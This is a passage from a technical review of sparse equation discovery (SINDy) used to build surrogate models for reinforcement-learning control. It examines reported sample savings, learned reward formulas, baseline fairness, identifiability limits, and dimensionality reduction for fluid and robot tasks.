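6. Add the new data to the store, refit the ensemble and rebuild the surrogate.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the policy is good enough.

For step 4, Zolman and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, improves the policy a little, then discards the batch and collects another. It therefore needs a lot of new data, which takes substantial resources to collect in the full environment but almost none in the surrogate.

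In Zolman and colleagues' 2024 version, N_off is 8,000 steps, or 80 seconds of simulated motion, for swing-up, a cart-and-pole task that starts with the pole hanging down. Each later round collects 1,000 real steps and makes 40 policy updates of 4,000 simulated steps each, so the policy trains on 160 simulated steps for each new real one. If the surrogate were perfect and PPO needed as many updates in it as in the full environment, the saving would approach 160×, whatever form the model took.

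They also varied the two counts, trying 250 to 2,000 real steps and 5 to 40 updates per round. Most combinations ended at about the same score. The ratio of real steps to updates mattered more than either number alone, and agents learned fastest per real step when they made many updates on little data. But a policy that trains too long in an inaccurate model learns the model's errors, and at the most extreme setting, 250 steps with 40 updates, the median agent never reached the score that Zolman and colleagues used as a threshold.

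A polynomial model's predictions can diverge within a few steps. Suppose a fitted model computes each new state as x + 0.1x², where x is the current state. Starting from 1, the state passes 10 on the twelfth step and ten trillion on the seventeenth. The agent learns nothing about the real machine from such a rollout. Zolman and colleagues therefore put a bounding box around the state space and reset the surrogate whenever a trajectory leaves it. For swing-up, the box allows the cart to move five units to either side and limits each velocity to 10. The angle enters the model as a sine and a cosine, so they also rescale the pair after each simulated step to make the squares add up to one. Both fixes require knowledge of the system that SINDy doesn't supply.

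Refitting the model was essential on the swing-up task. The first model was fitted to random motion, which included little data near the upright position, and it put the balance point in slightly the wrong place. An agent trained only in that model would drive the pole to the wrong angle and never balance it. Once the improving policy began to swing the pole higher, the new data corrected the model. At the start, the ensemble's variance was low only in a narrow band of states around the existing data. By the end, the agent's trajectories ran through regions of low variance.

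In the 2024 version, Zolman and colleagues keep the initial data and let only newer data expire. They do this so that data from the learned policy doesn't dominate the fit, because that policy's feedback can hide the effect of the actions.

### Learning the reward as well

The surrogate also needs a reward. On swing-up, a known formula computes it from the observed state. In the other four test environments, the observations don't contain enough information to compute it, so Zolman and colleagues fit a second sparse ensemble that predicts the recorded reward from the next state and the action. They refit this ensemble along with the dynamics model.

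Swimmer-v4 is a simulated robot with three segments that earns reward for the forward speed of its body. Its observations include the speed of its front tip but not that of its body. The learned reward was, to a good approximation, the tip's forward speed v_x. The 2024 version prints the whole formula, where θ₁ is the body's orientation:

$$\hat{r} = 0.917\,v_x - 0.086\,\theta_1^2 + 0.141\,v_x^2$$

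A reader can check whether this reward is sensible to maximise. The tip can't get further ahead of the body than the robot's own length, so over a long swim the first term adds up to nearly the right distance. The second term discourages turning away from the course. The third is suspicious because it rewards speed in either direction. A swimmer that jerked its tip back and forth at a speed of 1 without getting anywhere would receive 0.141 per step, as much as one that moved steadily forward at 0.15. The trained agents evidently didn't learn to do this, since they scored well on the true reward, but nobody could have spotted the flaw by inspecting a neural reward model.

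The Cylinder environment is harder. A cylinder stands in a flow and the agent applies a torque u to rotate it, with the aim of reducing drag. It observes only the lift coefficient L and an estimate of how fast the lift is changing, L̇. No formula gives drag from those two numbers. At the beginning of training, the learned reward actually rose when the true reward fell. After eight refits the two were well correlated, although the raw predictions were still poor from one moment to the next. Rewritten as a drag coefficient, the final formula in the 2024 version is

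$$\hat{C}_D = 1.52 + 0.008L + 0.010\dot{L} - 0.062L\dot{L} + 0.027L^2 + 0.134\dot{L}^2 + 0.006u - 0.033Lu + 0.205\dot{L}u + 0.051u^2$$

For any fixed torque this is a bowl over the two lift variables, and changing the torque shifts the bowl. Zolman and colleagues observe that drag is lowest at large torques, in either direction, and conclude that the best strategy is to apply the maximum torque and stay at the bottom of the bowl.

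In the formula, this advice depends on the lift and how fast it is changing. With no torque, the lowest predicted drag is 1.52. The maximum torque of π/2 lowers it to 1.44, but only where the lift is about −0.8 and falling at about 1.4 per second. If the lift is zero and steady, the same torque raises the drag to 1.65. Since the lift can't keep falling, the torque has to change direction as the lift starts to rise. The trained network does roughly this, switching between maximum torque in one direction and the other, with almost no values in between.

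In the remaining two environments, which also involve fluids, terms that multiply an action by a sensor reading dominate the learned rewards. Zolman and colleagues explain that the sensors are out in the flow and can't determine the forces on the surfaces by themselves, whereas the action provides some information about what is happening there.

### The reported savings

Across their five environments, Zolman and colleagues report that SINDy-RL needs 10 to 100 times fewer steps in the full environment than PPO.

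| Environment | Task | Reported saving over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | Swing a pole up on a cart and balance it | 100× |
| Swimmer-v4 | Swim as far as possible in a fixed time | 50×, with a best score nearly 30% higher |
| Cylinder | Reduce drag by rotating a cylinder | about 20× in the 2024 version |
| Pinball | Reduce the total drag on three cylinders | no separate figure |
| 3D Airfoil | Soften the effect of a gust on a wing, using three air jets | 14.47×, or 14 hours against 185 |

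The airfoil experiment shows why saving simulator steps is useful. Its simulator divides the flow into more than 72 million cells and takes about 45 seconds per step on four high-end graphics processors. The sparse surrogate, which works on a compressed version of the sensor data, takes 1 to 4 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor and fits into 10 kilobytes. After 25 refits, the median SINDy-RL agent matched the final score of the median PPO agent. In a gust test, the SINDy-RL policy reduced the peak lift error by 20.1% and the peak drag error by 7.0%, compared with no control. The best PPO agent reduced the peak lift error by 14.3% but increased the peak drag error by 5.7%.

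The figure for the cylinder compares the best SINDy-RL agent, which reduced drag by 8.7% after 4,600 real steps, with the best PPO agent, which reduced it by 8.9% after 100,000. After 13,000 steps, the better half of the SINDy-RL agents had outperformed the best PPO agent, and some reduced drag by 11%.

### How demanding were the comparisons?

PPO is easy to beat on sample efficiency because it discards its data after each update. SAC, which Arora and colleagues used, keeps old transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Zolman and colleagues use PPO as their model-free baseline throughout, and it is especially weak on Swimmer. They note in their 2024 version that PPO struggled to achieve anything meaningful there in earlier benchmarks. To give it a better chance, they trained a population of 20 agents with each method, regularly replacing the worst agents with altered copies of the best.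 This makes the comparison fairer, but a 50-fold saving over PPO on Swimmer still doesn't show how many samples SINDy-RL would save over SAC.

The factors also depend on when the baseline stopped training. In the cylinder experiment, PPO's 100,000 real steps were only 25 policy updates of 4,000 steps each, while the SINDy-RL agent had made about 200 updates by the time it had used 4,600 real steps. PPO may still have been improving when its training ended, in which case a longer run would have produced a better final policy and changed the factor. The airfoil baseline looks similarly short, since 185 hours at 45 seconds a step is about 15,000 steps if they ran one after another. Zolman and colleagues had a good reason to stop, because a single PPO update took over four hours on the cylinder. Their result is better evidence of what each method achieves on a limited budget than of how many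 steps PPO would eventually need.

Swing-up has the most informative baselines. Besides PPO, Zolman and colleagues ran their own algorithm with a linear library, the same algorithm with neural networks in place of SINDy (Dyna-NN), and MB-MPO, an existing method that trains a policy to adapt quickly to each member of an ensemble of neural models. Each had 20 random seeds. The linear models failed because they can't describe a pole with one equilibrium hanging down and another standing up. Both neural methods also failed. Dyna-NN had the same bounding box and angle correction as SINDy-RL, so the difference in results comes from the models and how they were trained.

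This comparison doesn't establish that neural models need 100 times more data. Zolman and colleagues suspect that both neural baselines would have worked with much larger datasets. They took most of the MB-MPO settings from Half-Cheetah, a running-robot task, because its state has a similar number of dimensions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's repair of MBPO on the DeepMind suite, which includes swing-up, suggests that a well-tuned neural model might close part of the gap. Someone without time to tune a neural model may still be better off with the quadratic library, which worked here when the networks failed.

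At each evaluation, Zolman and colleagues plotted an agent's best average score so far, so their curves can rise but never fall. This makes every method look slightly better than it is. The 2024 version of their paper describes a swing-up policy that became unstable near the upright position when training continued, and such a curve would hide that decline. Picking the best policy also requires testing. On swing-up, five evaluation episodes take 5,000 steps, five times what the agent collects between refits, and an engineer who chose a policy this way on a physical machine would have to run them.

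The variation between agents is a bigger concern in practice. On the cylinder, the bottom quarter of the 20 SINDy-RL agents performed poorly even after 13,000 steps. Zolman and colleagues blame unlucky initial weights combined with surrogates that diverge early in training and give misleading rewards. They suggest training a population and discarding the failures. But if each agent collects its own data, 20 agents with 4,600 steps each use 92,000 steps, nearly as many as one complete PPO run. The factor of 20 remains a fair comparison, since the best PPO agent also came from a group of 20. However, an engineer who can do only one run should expect roughly a one-in-four chance of a bad controller. A failed run would waste the most resources on the airfoil, where the computing budget allowed only four seeds.

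### Real steps or simulated steps?

*Learning from Less* (Dixit, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller saving, with 35% fewer training steps on Mountain Car (65,075 instead of 100,000) and 20% fewer on Lunar Lander, a game-like landing task (801,000 instead of 1,000,000). The team fitted its models to 75 real steps for Mountain Car and 1,000 for Lunar Lander. Subtracting these from the totals leaves exactly 65,000 and 800,000, so almost all the counted steps seem to be simulated. The percentages therefore measure how long the agent practised, mostly in simulation, where steps are easier to collect than real ones.

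Counting only the real steps gives ratios of about 1,300 and 1,000, which would be the largest savings in this literature. These savings aren't genuine either, because the count leaves out the training of the agents that collected the data. Dixit and colleagues used agents that were already trained, following the trained policy for 80% of the actions and acting at random for the rest. If that training took as many steps as the baseline run, the real total for Mountain Car would be 100,075, slightly more than without SINDy. Someone who already has a trained agent for a task also rarely needs to train a second one.

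The experiment does show that a few good trajectories can be enough to replace a simulator. Agents trained in the surrogate learned very similar strategies to those trained in the original environment, except that the surrogate's Lunar Lander agent fired its main engine more often at high altitude. The library again made a large difference. Adding trigonometric terms reduced the error on Mountain Car from 5.3 × 10⁻³ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. Dixit and colleagues also stress correlations above 0.99 between predicted and true states, but these are weaker evidence because the car barely moves in one step, so a model that predicted no change would correlate strongly too.

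Abdelsalam and colleagues count real episodes, which is closer to what an engineer wants to reduce. They control a bi-rotor, a beam with a propeller at each end that mimics helicopter dynamics. They use TD3, which, like SAC, learns from a buffer of stored transitions. The agent trains in the full environment throughout. Every so often, the method refits the SINDy model and adds simulated rollouts to the buffer, so the agent learns from both real and simulated experience.

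The first model was built from 10 seconds of data, recorded while the input swept through a range of frequencies. It predicted the rotor speeds well but the beam's angles poorly, and adding data from training largely fixed this. With 400 or 800 simulated rollouts, the agent improved faster than TD3 alone, although all versions ended at nearly the same average reward. TD3 needed about 4,500 episodes to learn to follow a sine wave, and the combined method needed about 2,500. At 20 seconds an episode, the combined method took 14 hours of operation instead of 25.

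This is a saving of 1.8×, far below the factors for SINDy-RL. At least some of the difference comes from how the two methods use simulated practice. SINDy-RL replaces nearly all real practice with it, while Abdelsalam and colleagues only add it to real practice, so their agent still spends every episode in the full environment. This lets real data keep correcting the agent when the model is wrong. The TD3 baseline also needs fewer samples than PPO. The evidence is thin because the paper doesn't report the number of random seeds. It is also unclear whether the hours would be spent on a physical machine, because the introduction refers to a laboratory set-up but the conclusion describes simulations.

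Results from hardware are only beginning to appear. *Physics-informed sparse reinforcement learning for hybrid VTOL* (2026) applies SINDy-RL to a drone that takes off vertically. It reports reliable tracking and changes of flight mode, with the method running in real time on a small onboard computer. The prototype was tethered to a test bench and was not tested in free flight.

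## When are the recovered equations true, and when do they only predict well?

A short equation can predict well and still be wrong, which matters to anyone who reads it to learn how a machine works. In *SINDy-PI*, Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020) judge a learned equation separately on its predictions, terms and coefficients, and warn that good predictions don't guarantee the right terms.

### Terms that the data cannot separate

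The vehicle's log has four samples, all at a speed of 1 or −1, so the library's v² column is 1 in every sample, the same as a constant column. Suppose the vehicle were on a slope that reduced its acceleration by 0.3 at any speed. With the library {v, u, v²}, the regression would return the term −0.3v² and fit noise-free data perfectly. At speed 3, the slope would still reduce the acceleration by 0.3, but the equation's term would reduce it by 2.7.

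More samples at the same two speeds wouldn't help. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) examines which trajectories let a method recover an equation, and finds that chaotic motion is neither an obstacle nor a requirement. The trajectory has to visit states where the candidate equations give different predictions. If the predictions differ only slightly there, more data, less noise or a narrower library can still make it possible to tell the equations apart, but no amount of data from those states can do so if the predictions are identical.

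A policy can cause the same problem, as the log recorded under u = 1 − v did earlier. With the simpler policy u = −v, which brings the vehicle to rest, and dynamics of the form av + bu, the log only ever contains

$$av + bu = (a-b)\,v$$

A fit can recover only the difference a − b, which is −2.5 for the true values a = −0.5 and b = 2. The pair a = −4.5 and b = −2 fits equally well, although in that model opening the throttle slows the vehicle down. The sparsity penalty makes things worse here because it favors −2.5v alone over the true equation, which has two terms. A small ridge penalty gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, a = −1.25 and b = 1.25. This answer looks plausible, but it puts the top speed at full throttle at 1 instead of 4.

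The random disturbance that Brunton and colleagues add to the input removes the ambiguity. If e is the disturbance, then u = −v + e and the right-hand side becomes

$$av + bu = (a-b)\,v + b\,e$$

Since e varies independently of the speed, its coefficient gives b, and a follows from the difference. The precision depends on how much the agent explores. If the acceleration readings have a typical error σ and the disturbance has a typical size s, then N samples determine b to within roughly σ/(s√N). With σ = 0.1, s = 0.1 and 100 samples, the error is about 0.1. If the agent has nearly settled on its actions and s has shrunk to 0.01, the same number of samples gives an error of about 1, which is half the true value of b. Reducing the error to 0.1 then takes 10,000 samples.

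Even a large dataset from a trained policy can therefore lead to the wrong equations. Such a policy also keeps returning to the same few states. Measurement noise affects the input as well as the measured output, because the policy closes the throttle when the speedometer reads high. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that methods that ignore this feedback can miss the true system even with infinite data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example with three unknown parameters, two of which are impossible to tell apart while a controller is running.

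One precaution is to finish fitting the model before using it for control, as Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton did in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017). Dyna-style training can't do this, because it has to refit the model as the policy improves.

Sparsity can itself make a system harder to identify. For example, suppose two separate tanks each drain at a rate equal to their own level, and the second starts half as full as the first. The second level y then stays at half the first level x, so dy/dt = −y and dy/dt = −x/2 fit equally well, even though the second equation wrongly links the tanks. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) shows that estimates for sparse systems can fit the observations closely and still be wrong. Practitioners often overlook this problem because of a well-known result that linear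 equations are identifiable with probability 1. A new experiment can expose the mistake. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) gives two systems that behave identically in one experiment and differently in the next. For the tanks, starting again with different proportions would be enough.

Some terms are inseparable in every experiment. The 2024 version of SINDy-RL prints this learned equation for the cart's velocity in the swing-up task, where θ is the pole's angle from upright:

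$$\dot{x}_{k+1} = 0.998\,\dot{x}_k + 0.063\,u_k + 0.032\cos^2(\theta_k)\,u_k + 0.030\sin^2(\theta_k)\,u_k$$

The angle hardly changes the effect of the force, although the equation appears to make that effect depend on the angle in two ways. The squares of the sine and cosine add to 1, so the three force terms reduce to 0.093u + 0.002cos²(θ)u. Zolman and colleagues left the constant out of their library because of this identity, but the same redundancy remained among the terms that multiply the force.

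### A library without the right form

The true cart-pole equations contain a fraction, because the cart and the pole push on each other and their combined resistance to a push depends on the angle. With all masses and lengths set to 1, Kaheman and colleagues give the pole's angular acceleration as

$$\ddot{\phi} = \frac{19.62\sin\phi - F\cos\phi - \sin\phi\cos\phi\,\dot{\phi}^2}{2-\cos^2\phi}$$

where φ is the angle from upright and F is the force on the cart. No sum of a few polynomials and sines equals this expression exactly. SINDy-PI, the method that Kaheman and colleagues propose, gets around the problem by multiplying through by the denominator. The acceleration then appears on both sides, but every piece is a simple term:

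$$2\ddot{\phi} = \cos^2\!\phi\;\ddot{\phi} + 19.62\sin\phi - F\cos\phi - \sin\phi\cos\phi\,\dot{\phi}^2$$

The algorithm finds such an equation as follows:

1. Build a library of functions of the state and input, and include products of such functions with the acceleration.
2. Move one candidate term to the left-hand side and fit a sparse combination of the other terms to it.
3. Repeat this for every candidate, in parallel if possible. A term that belongs in the equation should give a short, accurate fit, and a term that doesn't should give a long, inaccurate one.
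4. Solve the results for the acceleration and keep the one that predicts it best on held-out data.

An earlier method, implicit-SINDy, looked for coefficients that make the weighted sum of the library terms zero. That calculation is extremely sensitive to noise. On a model of an enzyme reaction, SINDy-PI tolerated more than 100,000 times as much noise. The engineer still has to keep terms that combine into identities out of the library. For example, the equation φ̈ = sin²φ φ̈ + cos²φ φ̈ is short and perfectly accurate, but it holds for any machine because sin²φ + cos²φ = 1.

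Kaheman and colleagues tested SINDy-PI on a simulated cart-pole, using 16 seconds of data and about 50 library functions. These are the coefficients it found for the pole:

| Noise | sin φ (true 19.62) | F cos φ (true −1) | sin φ cos φ φ̇² (true −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.618 | −1.0005 | −0.9999 |
| 0.005 | 19.6135 | −1.171 | −0.9996 |
| 0.02 | 19.5881 | not found | −0.4912 |

The force term was the first to disappear, probably because the force never exceeded 0.7 in the training data, while the gravity term can reach 19.62. Kaheman and colleagues report that models fitted at noise levels above 0.01 still predict the motion over short periods. But an agent could do little with a model that lacks the force term, because in it pushing the cart has no direct effect on the pole. They also tried a double pendulum. At a noise level of 0.05, the equation for its second arm was reduced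 from a fraction with four terms in the numerator to the single term φ̈₂ = 70.9 sin(φ₁ − φ₂), so a preference for short equations would have favored the wrong one.

Kaheman and colleagues also show that a model fitted with a library that has no fractions can be accurate near the training data but wrong farther away. The enzyme model is dx/dt = 0.6 − 1.5x/(0.3 + x), where x is the concentration of the substance the enzyme breaks down. They fitted a fifth-order polynomial to 22 noise-free time steps that started at x = 0.24. At x = 0.2, where the true rate is zero, the polynomial gives −0.0001. At x = 0.6 it gives −0.48 instead of −0.40, and at x = 1 it gives −4.5 instead of −0.55. SINDy-PI recovered the fraction from the same data.

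A library can't compensate for missing measurements either. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) applies SINDy to the Oregonator, a three-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction. With clean data on all three variables, SINDy recovered the equations exactly. With data on only two, it failed to reproduce the oscillations, even with polynomials up to eighth order. It also failed with 5% noise.

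Given these failures, the success of SINDy-RL is surprising. Zolman and colleagues point out that none of its five environments has polynomial dynamics, yet polynomial models were good enough to train controllers. They knew of SINDy-PI and chose not to use it. For swing-up, polynomial models may work because the pole is much lighter than the cart. The denominator in the cart-pole equations is M + m sin²φ, where M is the cart's mass and m is the pole's. With equal masses, the denominator doubles as the pole moves from vertical to horizontal. If the pole is much lighter, the denominator barely changes, and products of sines, cosines and speeds come close to the true dynamics. The force coefficient in the learned cart equation varies only between 0.093 and 0.095, which fits this explanation.

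The learned equation for the pole's angular velocity is less accurate:

$$\dot{\theta}_{k+1} = \dot{\theta}_k + 0.148\sin\theta_k - 0.142\cos(\theta_k)\,u_k + \left(0.005\,x_k - 0.007\,x_k^2 + 0.004\,x_k\cos\theta_k\right)u_k$$

Away from the ends of the rail, the cart's position x shouldn't affect the pole, so the terms in brackets are spurious. They are zero in the middle of the rail, but at x = 5, the limit Zolman and colleagues set for the surrogate, they reverse the effect of a push on a hanging pole, from 0.142 to −0.028. The agent has little incentive to go there, because the reward falls as the cart leaves the middle. An engineer who planned to use the model on a longer rail could find the fault by reading the equation.

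A small error in the equations can shift the balance point. As the previous section described, the first swing-up model put this unstable equilibrium at the wrong angle until new data corrected it. Suppose a model added a false term of 0.01 cos θ to the equation above. Each predicted velocity would be off by at most 0.01, which is hard to see on a plot where velocities range up to 10. But in the model, the pole would balance where 0.148 sin θ + 0.01 cos θ = 0, almost four degrees from upright. After the first fit, Zolman and colleagues' agent could swing the pole above the horizontal in the surrogate but couldn't keep it up. By the 25th update, it succeeded in both environments.

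The variance of an ensemble's predictions can reveal gaps in the data but not an error that all the models share. Suppose the vehicle's true drag were −0.5v³ and the log contained only speeds of 1 and −1, where v³ equals v. Every model with the library {v, u} would then fit −0.5v + 2u to a noise-free log, and the ensemble's variance would be zero at every speed. All the models would predict a top speed of 4 at full throttle, while the real vehicle would stop accelerating at 1.6. Noisy readings would make the models disagree somewhat at high speeds, but more samples at the same two speeds would shrink the disagreement without improving the prediction. To find this error, the engineer has to compare predictions with real measurements at other speeds. SINDy-RL can do this each time it runs a new policy in the full environment.

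### Systems that are not sparse

Researchers also build sparsity into neural world models, on the assumption that each variable of the next state depends on only a few current variables. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on eight simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The researchers ran trained policies for a million steps per task and had the simulator compute its Jacobian at each step, a table of derivatives showing how a small change in each current variable or action affects each variable of the next state. A zero entry means that a small change has no effect.

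Pandaram and colleagues looked for three kinds of sparsity. Global sparsity, where the same entries are zero at every step, was rare. Four tasks had no such entries among the state variables, and no task had any among the actions. The running cheetah and the walker each had 17 out of 324, a reaching arm had 3 out of 16, and a swimmer had 30 out of 256. These counts would result if one coordinate (two for the swimmer) affected only itself, as a robot's position on flat ground would. Cart-pole doesn't fit this pattern. They found no constant zeros there, although the textbook equations also ignore the cart's position.

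State-dependent sparsity, where the zeros depend on what the robot is doing, was more common. For example, more variables affect one another when a robotic finger pushes an object than when the object spins freely. The third kind, temporal sparsity, also appeared. The pattern of zeros often stayed the same for many steps and then changed abruptly, such as when a string between a ball and a cup pulled tight. All the data came from trained policies, so other behaviour might produce different patterns.

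These results don't directly contradict SINDy, which assumes few terms in each equation, not few connections between variables. The vehicle's equation has only two terms, but both the speed and the throttle affect the next speed, so its Jacobian has no zeros. The abrupt changes are a bigger problem for SINDy, because a single polynomial can't describe a robot both with and without contact. In the swimmer task, Zolman and colleagues avoided a similar abrupt change by ending simulated rollouts before a joint reached its limit.

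Pandaram and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same data and found far fewer zeros in the networks' Jacobians than in the simulator's. Adding the true Jacobians to the training increased the number of zeros but barely changed prediction accuracy. A network can evidently predict the next state about as well without learning which variables affect it.

### How accurate does a model have to be?

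In *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model*, Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov (2024) compared true and false formulas as training environments. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose formulas for the observed transitions. A numerical optimiser then adjusted the constants, and an SAC agent trained on short rollouts from the best formulas. They trained one version of the transformer on randomly generated formulas and another on data from the agent's own task. Only the second version produced formulas that resembled the true dynamics.

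On a pendulum task, the task-specific version reproduced the simulator's equation exactly, including its limits on torque and speed. The transformer had already trained on 250,000 transitions from the same pendulum, so this was hardly a discovery. The exact formula predicted longer rollouts much better, but the agent learned no faster with it. Gorodetskiy and colleagues suggest this is because their rollouts lasted only one or two steps. Even with the general-purpose transformer, the agent needed fewer real samples than SAC or Dreamer-v3, an agent that trains inside a neural world model. The results are averages over only three runs.

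A model used to train a controller therefore needs to rank actions correctly in the states the agent will visit, over the length of its rollouts. Moderate errors in the coefficients often do little harm. For example, if an engineer used the vehicle's learned equation, −0.50v + 1.96u, to choose a constant throttle for speed 1, the vehicle would settle at 1.02. A test drive would reveal this error, and feedback could reduce it.

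A safety proof requires more, because it has to cover every state the machine might reach. From the same equation, an engineer could prove that the vehicle never exceeds 3.92 at full throttle when starting from rest. But the real vehicle reaches 4. The proof holds only for the equation, so the engineer also needs a bound on the model's error. If drag were at least 0.48v and the throttle coefficient at most 2.05, the speed could never exceed 4.27. But the engineer can't use the ensemble to justify such bounds at speeds where it has no data, because drag might follow a different law there.

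A scientific claim requires the equation to have the right terms. The vehicle's log supports a drag of about 0.5 at speed 1. To claim that drag grows in proportion to speed, an engineer would have to rule out the cubic law, which fits all four samples just as well. At speed 2, the linear law predicts a drag of 1 and the cubic law predicts 4, so a short run at that speed would decide between them.

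## Can sparse identification handle systems with many variables?

SINDy's library grows much faster than the number of variables. In a polynomial library up to degree p, every term is a product of p factors, and each factor is either one of the n variables or the number 1. In a cubic library for the vehicle, for example, v²u is v·v·u and v is v·1·1. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so a term is a choice of p items from n + 1 kinds, with repeats allowed. One can draw such a choice as p dots, with n bars to separate the kinds. Choosing which of the n + p symbols are dots fixes the term, so the number of terms is

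$$\binom{n+p}{p} = \frac{(n+p)!}{n!\,p!}$$

A polynomial library of degree 2 has 28 terms for six variables. The airfoil example in SINDy-RL has 318 velocity readings and three jets, and a library of the same degree for these 321 variables has 52,003 terms. At degree 3 it would have 5.6 million.

At 45 seconds per simulator step, collecting as many samples as there are library terms would take 27 days. Sparse regression sometimes works with fewer samples, but neighbouring sensors in a flow give similar readings, so many library columns would be nearly proportional and the regression would struggle to tell which terms belong in the model. Even a perfect fit would have 318 equations, one per reading, which is too many to read easily.

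### Projecting the sensors onto a few patterns

The usual linear remedy is the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix. It takes the matrix X, with one row of readings for each moment, and writes it as

$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^T$$

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are patterns across the sensors, known as modes. They are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The diagonal matrix S ranks them by how much of the recorded data each one accounts for. The engineer keeps the first r modes and replaces each new set of readings x with r coefficients:

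$$a_i = \mathbf{v}_i^T\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Suppose the vehicle has one speedometer on its front wheels and one on its rear wheels. They nearly always agree, so the leading mode is (1, 1)/√2 and its coefficient is a = √2 v. The equation of motion becomes da/dt = −0.5a + 2.83u, with the same drag rate and a rescaled throttle term. The second mode, (1, −1)/√2, measures the difference between the two readings. That difference is close to zero in ordinary driving, so the SVD ranks the mode last and the engineer drops it. But a controller meant to prevent skids would need the difference, because it shows when the wheels slip.

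Zolman and colleagues used this projection for two of their flows. They reduced the pinball flow's 70 velocity readings to 10 coefficients, which cuts a quadratic library from 2,556 terms to 66. They reduced the airfoil's 318 readings to two coefficients. A quadratic library of those two coefficients and the three jets has 21 terms.

Each coefficient gives the strength of one fixed pattern of velocities, called a mode. *Cavity flow*, a tutorial for the main SINDy software package, PySINDy, writes a whole flow field as a sum of modes multiplied by coefficients that change over time, and uses the coefficients as training data. An engineer can draw a mode as arrows at the sensor positions and see, for instance, a swirl behind the wing. But a mode may not match any quantity the engineer would have chosen to measure, and its sign is arbitrary. The modes also depend on the recorded data, so a pattern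 that appears only when the agent acts may be missing.

Two coefficients are enough for a simulation with 72 million cells, possibly because a pair can track the strength and timing of one repeating pattern, such as the vortices that a wing sheds. The agent also observes only these two coefficients. Its success against the gust shows that they are enough for a useful controller, but not how much better an agent that observed more coefficients would do.

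A projection that loses little of the data can still give a poor dynamics model. In the cavity flow, PySINDy projects the known fluid equations onto the leading modes. The discarded modes contain little energy, yet the reduced model drifts from the full simulation even with 64 modes. Small swirls drain energy from large ones, so a model without the small swirls can predict the large ones incorrectly. Fitting a SINDy model to the mode coefficients instead of projecting the equations lets the regression compensate for some of the discarded modes' effect.

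### Learning the variables and the equation together

A linear projection is inefficient when the data follow a curve. A single angle describes the filmed pendulum, but its recorded positions trace an arc, so no single mode can reproduce them. An autoencoder can handle such cases. Its encoder network compresses the readings x into a short vector z, and its decoder network ψ reconstructs x from z. But if training only rewards good reconstruction, the variables in z need not obey a short equation.

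In 2019 Kathleen Champion and her colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder and the sparse model together. Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, give the loss that this method minimises:

$$\lVert x-\psi(z)\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert \dot x-\nabla_z\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert \dot z-\Theta(z)\Xi\rVert^2+\lambda_3\lVert\Xi\rVert_1$$

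The first term is the reconstruction error. The second and third are the errors in the predicted rates of change of the readings and of z. The last is the LASSO penalty on the coefficients. With only the last two terms, the encoder could map every reading to zero, and the equation dz/dt = 0 would make both terms zero.

This version needs derivatives of the readings and has no place for actions. Wolf and colleagues remove both limitations. Their surrogate makes a prediction in three steps:

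1. One encoder compresses the state x_t into z_t, and another compresses the action u_t into w_t.
2. A sparse model predicts the next latent state, Θ(z_t, w_t)Ξ.
3. The state decoder ψ_x turns this prediction back into readings.

The loss, with the weights that they used, is

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-\psi_x(\Theta(z_t,w_t)\Xi)\rVert^2+\lVert x_t-\psi_x(z_t)\rVert^2+\lVert u_t-\psi_u(w_t)\rVert^2+\lVert\Xi\rVert_1$$

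where ψ_u decodes the action. Gradient descent adjusts the networks and the coefficients at the same time, without the thresholding step of ordinary SINDy. A PPO agent then trains in the surrogate, with a known formula for the reward.

The two test systems are governed by partial differential equations. The first, Burgers' equation, is a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow. The simulator tracks the velocity at 256 points around a loop, and the agent has to bring the fluid to rest using eight actuators. With two latent states and two latent actions, the library has 11 terms, while the same kind of library for the raw readings and actions would have almost 2.9 million. The second system is a fluid in a square box, described by 882 velocity values. The agent has to reproduce a target flow by setting the speed along the top edge.

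The agent spends k − 1 of every k training rounds in the surrogate, so k largely determines the saving in advance. The experiments show how much reward the agent loses in exchange. In this table, rewards closer to zero are better, and "later" means the four seconds after the one-second training period.

| Test | Method | Real steps | Reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, all 256 readings | PPO | 12,000 | −8.5 | −2.6 |
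| | Surrogate, k = 5 | 2,400 | −17.2 | −10.6 |
| | Surrogate, k = 10 | 1,200 | −17.2 | −45.3 |
| Burgers, 48 readings | PPO | 12,000 | −85.4 | −14.5 |
| | Surrogate, k = 5 | 2,400 | −52.0 | −6.5 |
| | Surrogate, k = 10 | 1,200 | −82.5 | −10.4 |
| Box, 882 readings | PPO | 97,280 | −24.9 | |
| | Surrogate, 6 latent states | 19,456 | −3.6 | |
| | Surrogate, 3 latent states | 19,456 | −60.1 | |

Wolf and colleagues say the method nearly matches PPO with all 256 readings. This seems generous, since its penalty was twice PPO's in the first second and, at k = 10, 17 times PPO's afterwards. With 48 readings the surrogate did better on average, though they note that the difference isn't significant given the spread between runs. At k = 15 the surrogate was too inaccurate to train an agent.

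The agents trained in the surrogate also performed worse under new conditions. In one test, the fluid started with a smooth bump five times as high as any training value, and the diffusion that smooths the flow was 100 times weaker. After the first second of control, PPO's penalty was about 2,700, while the other agents' penalties ranged from 15,000 to 35,000.

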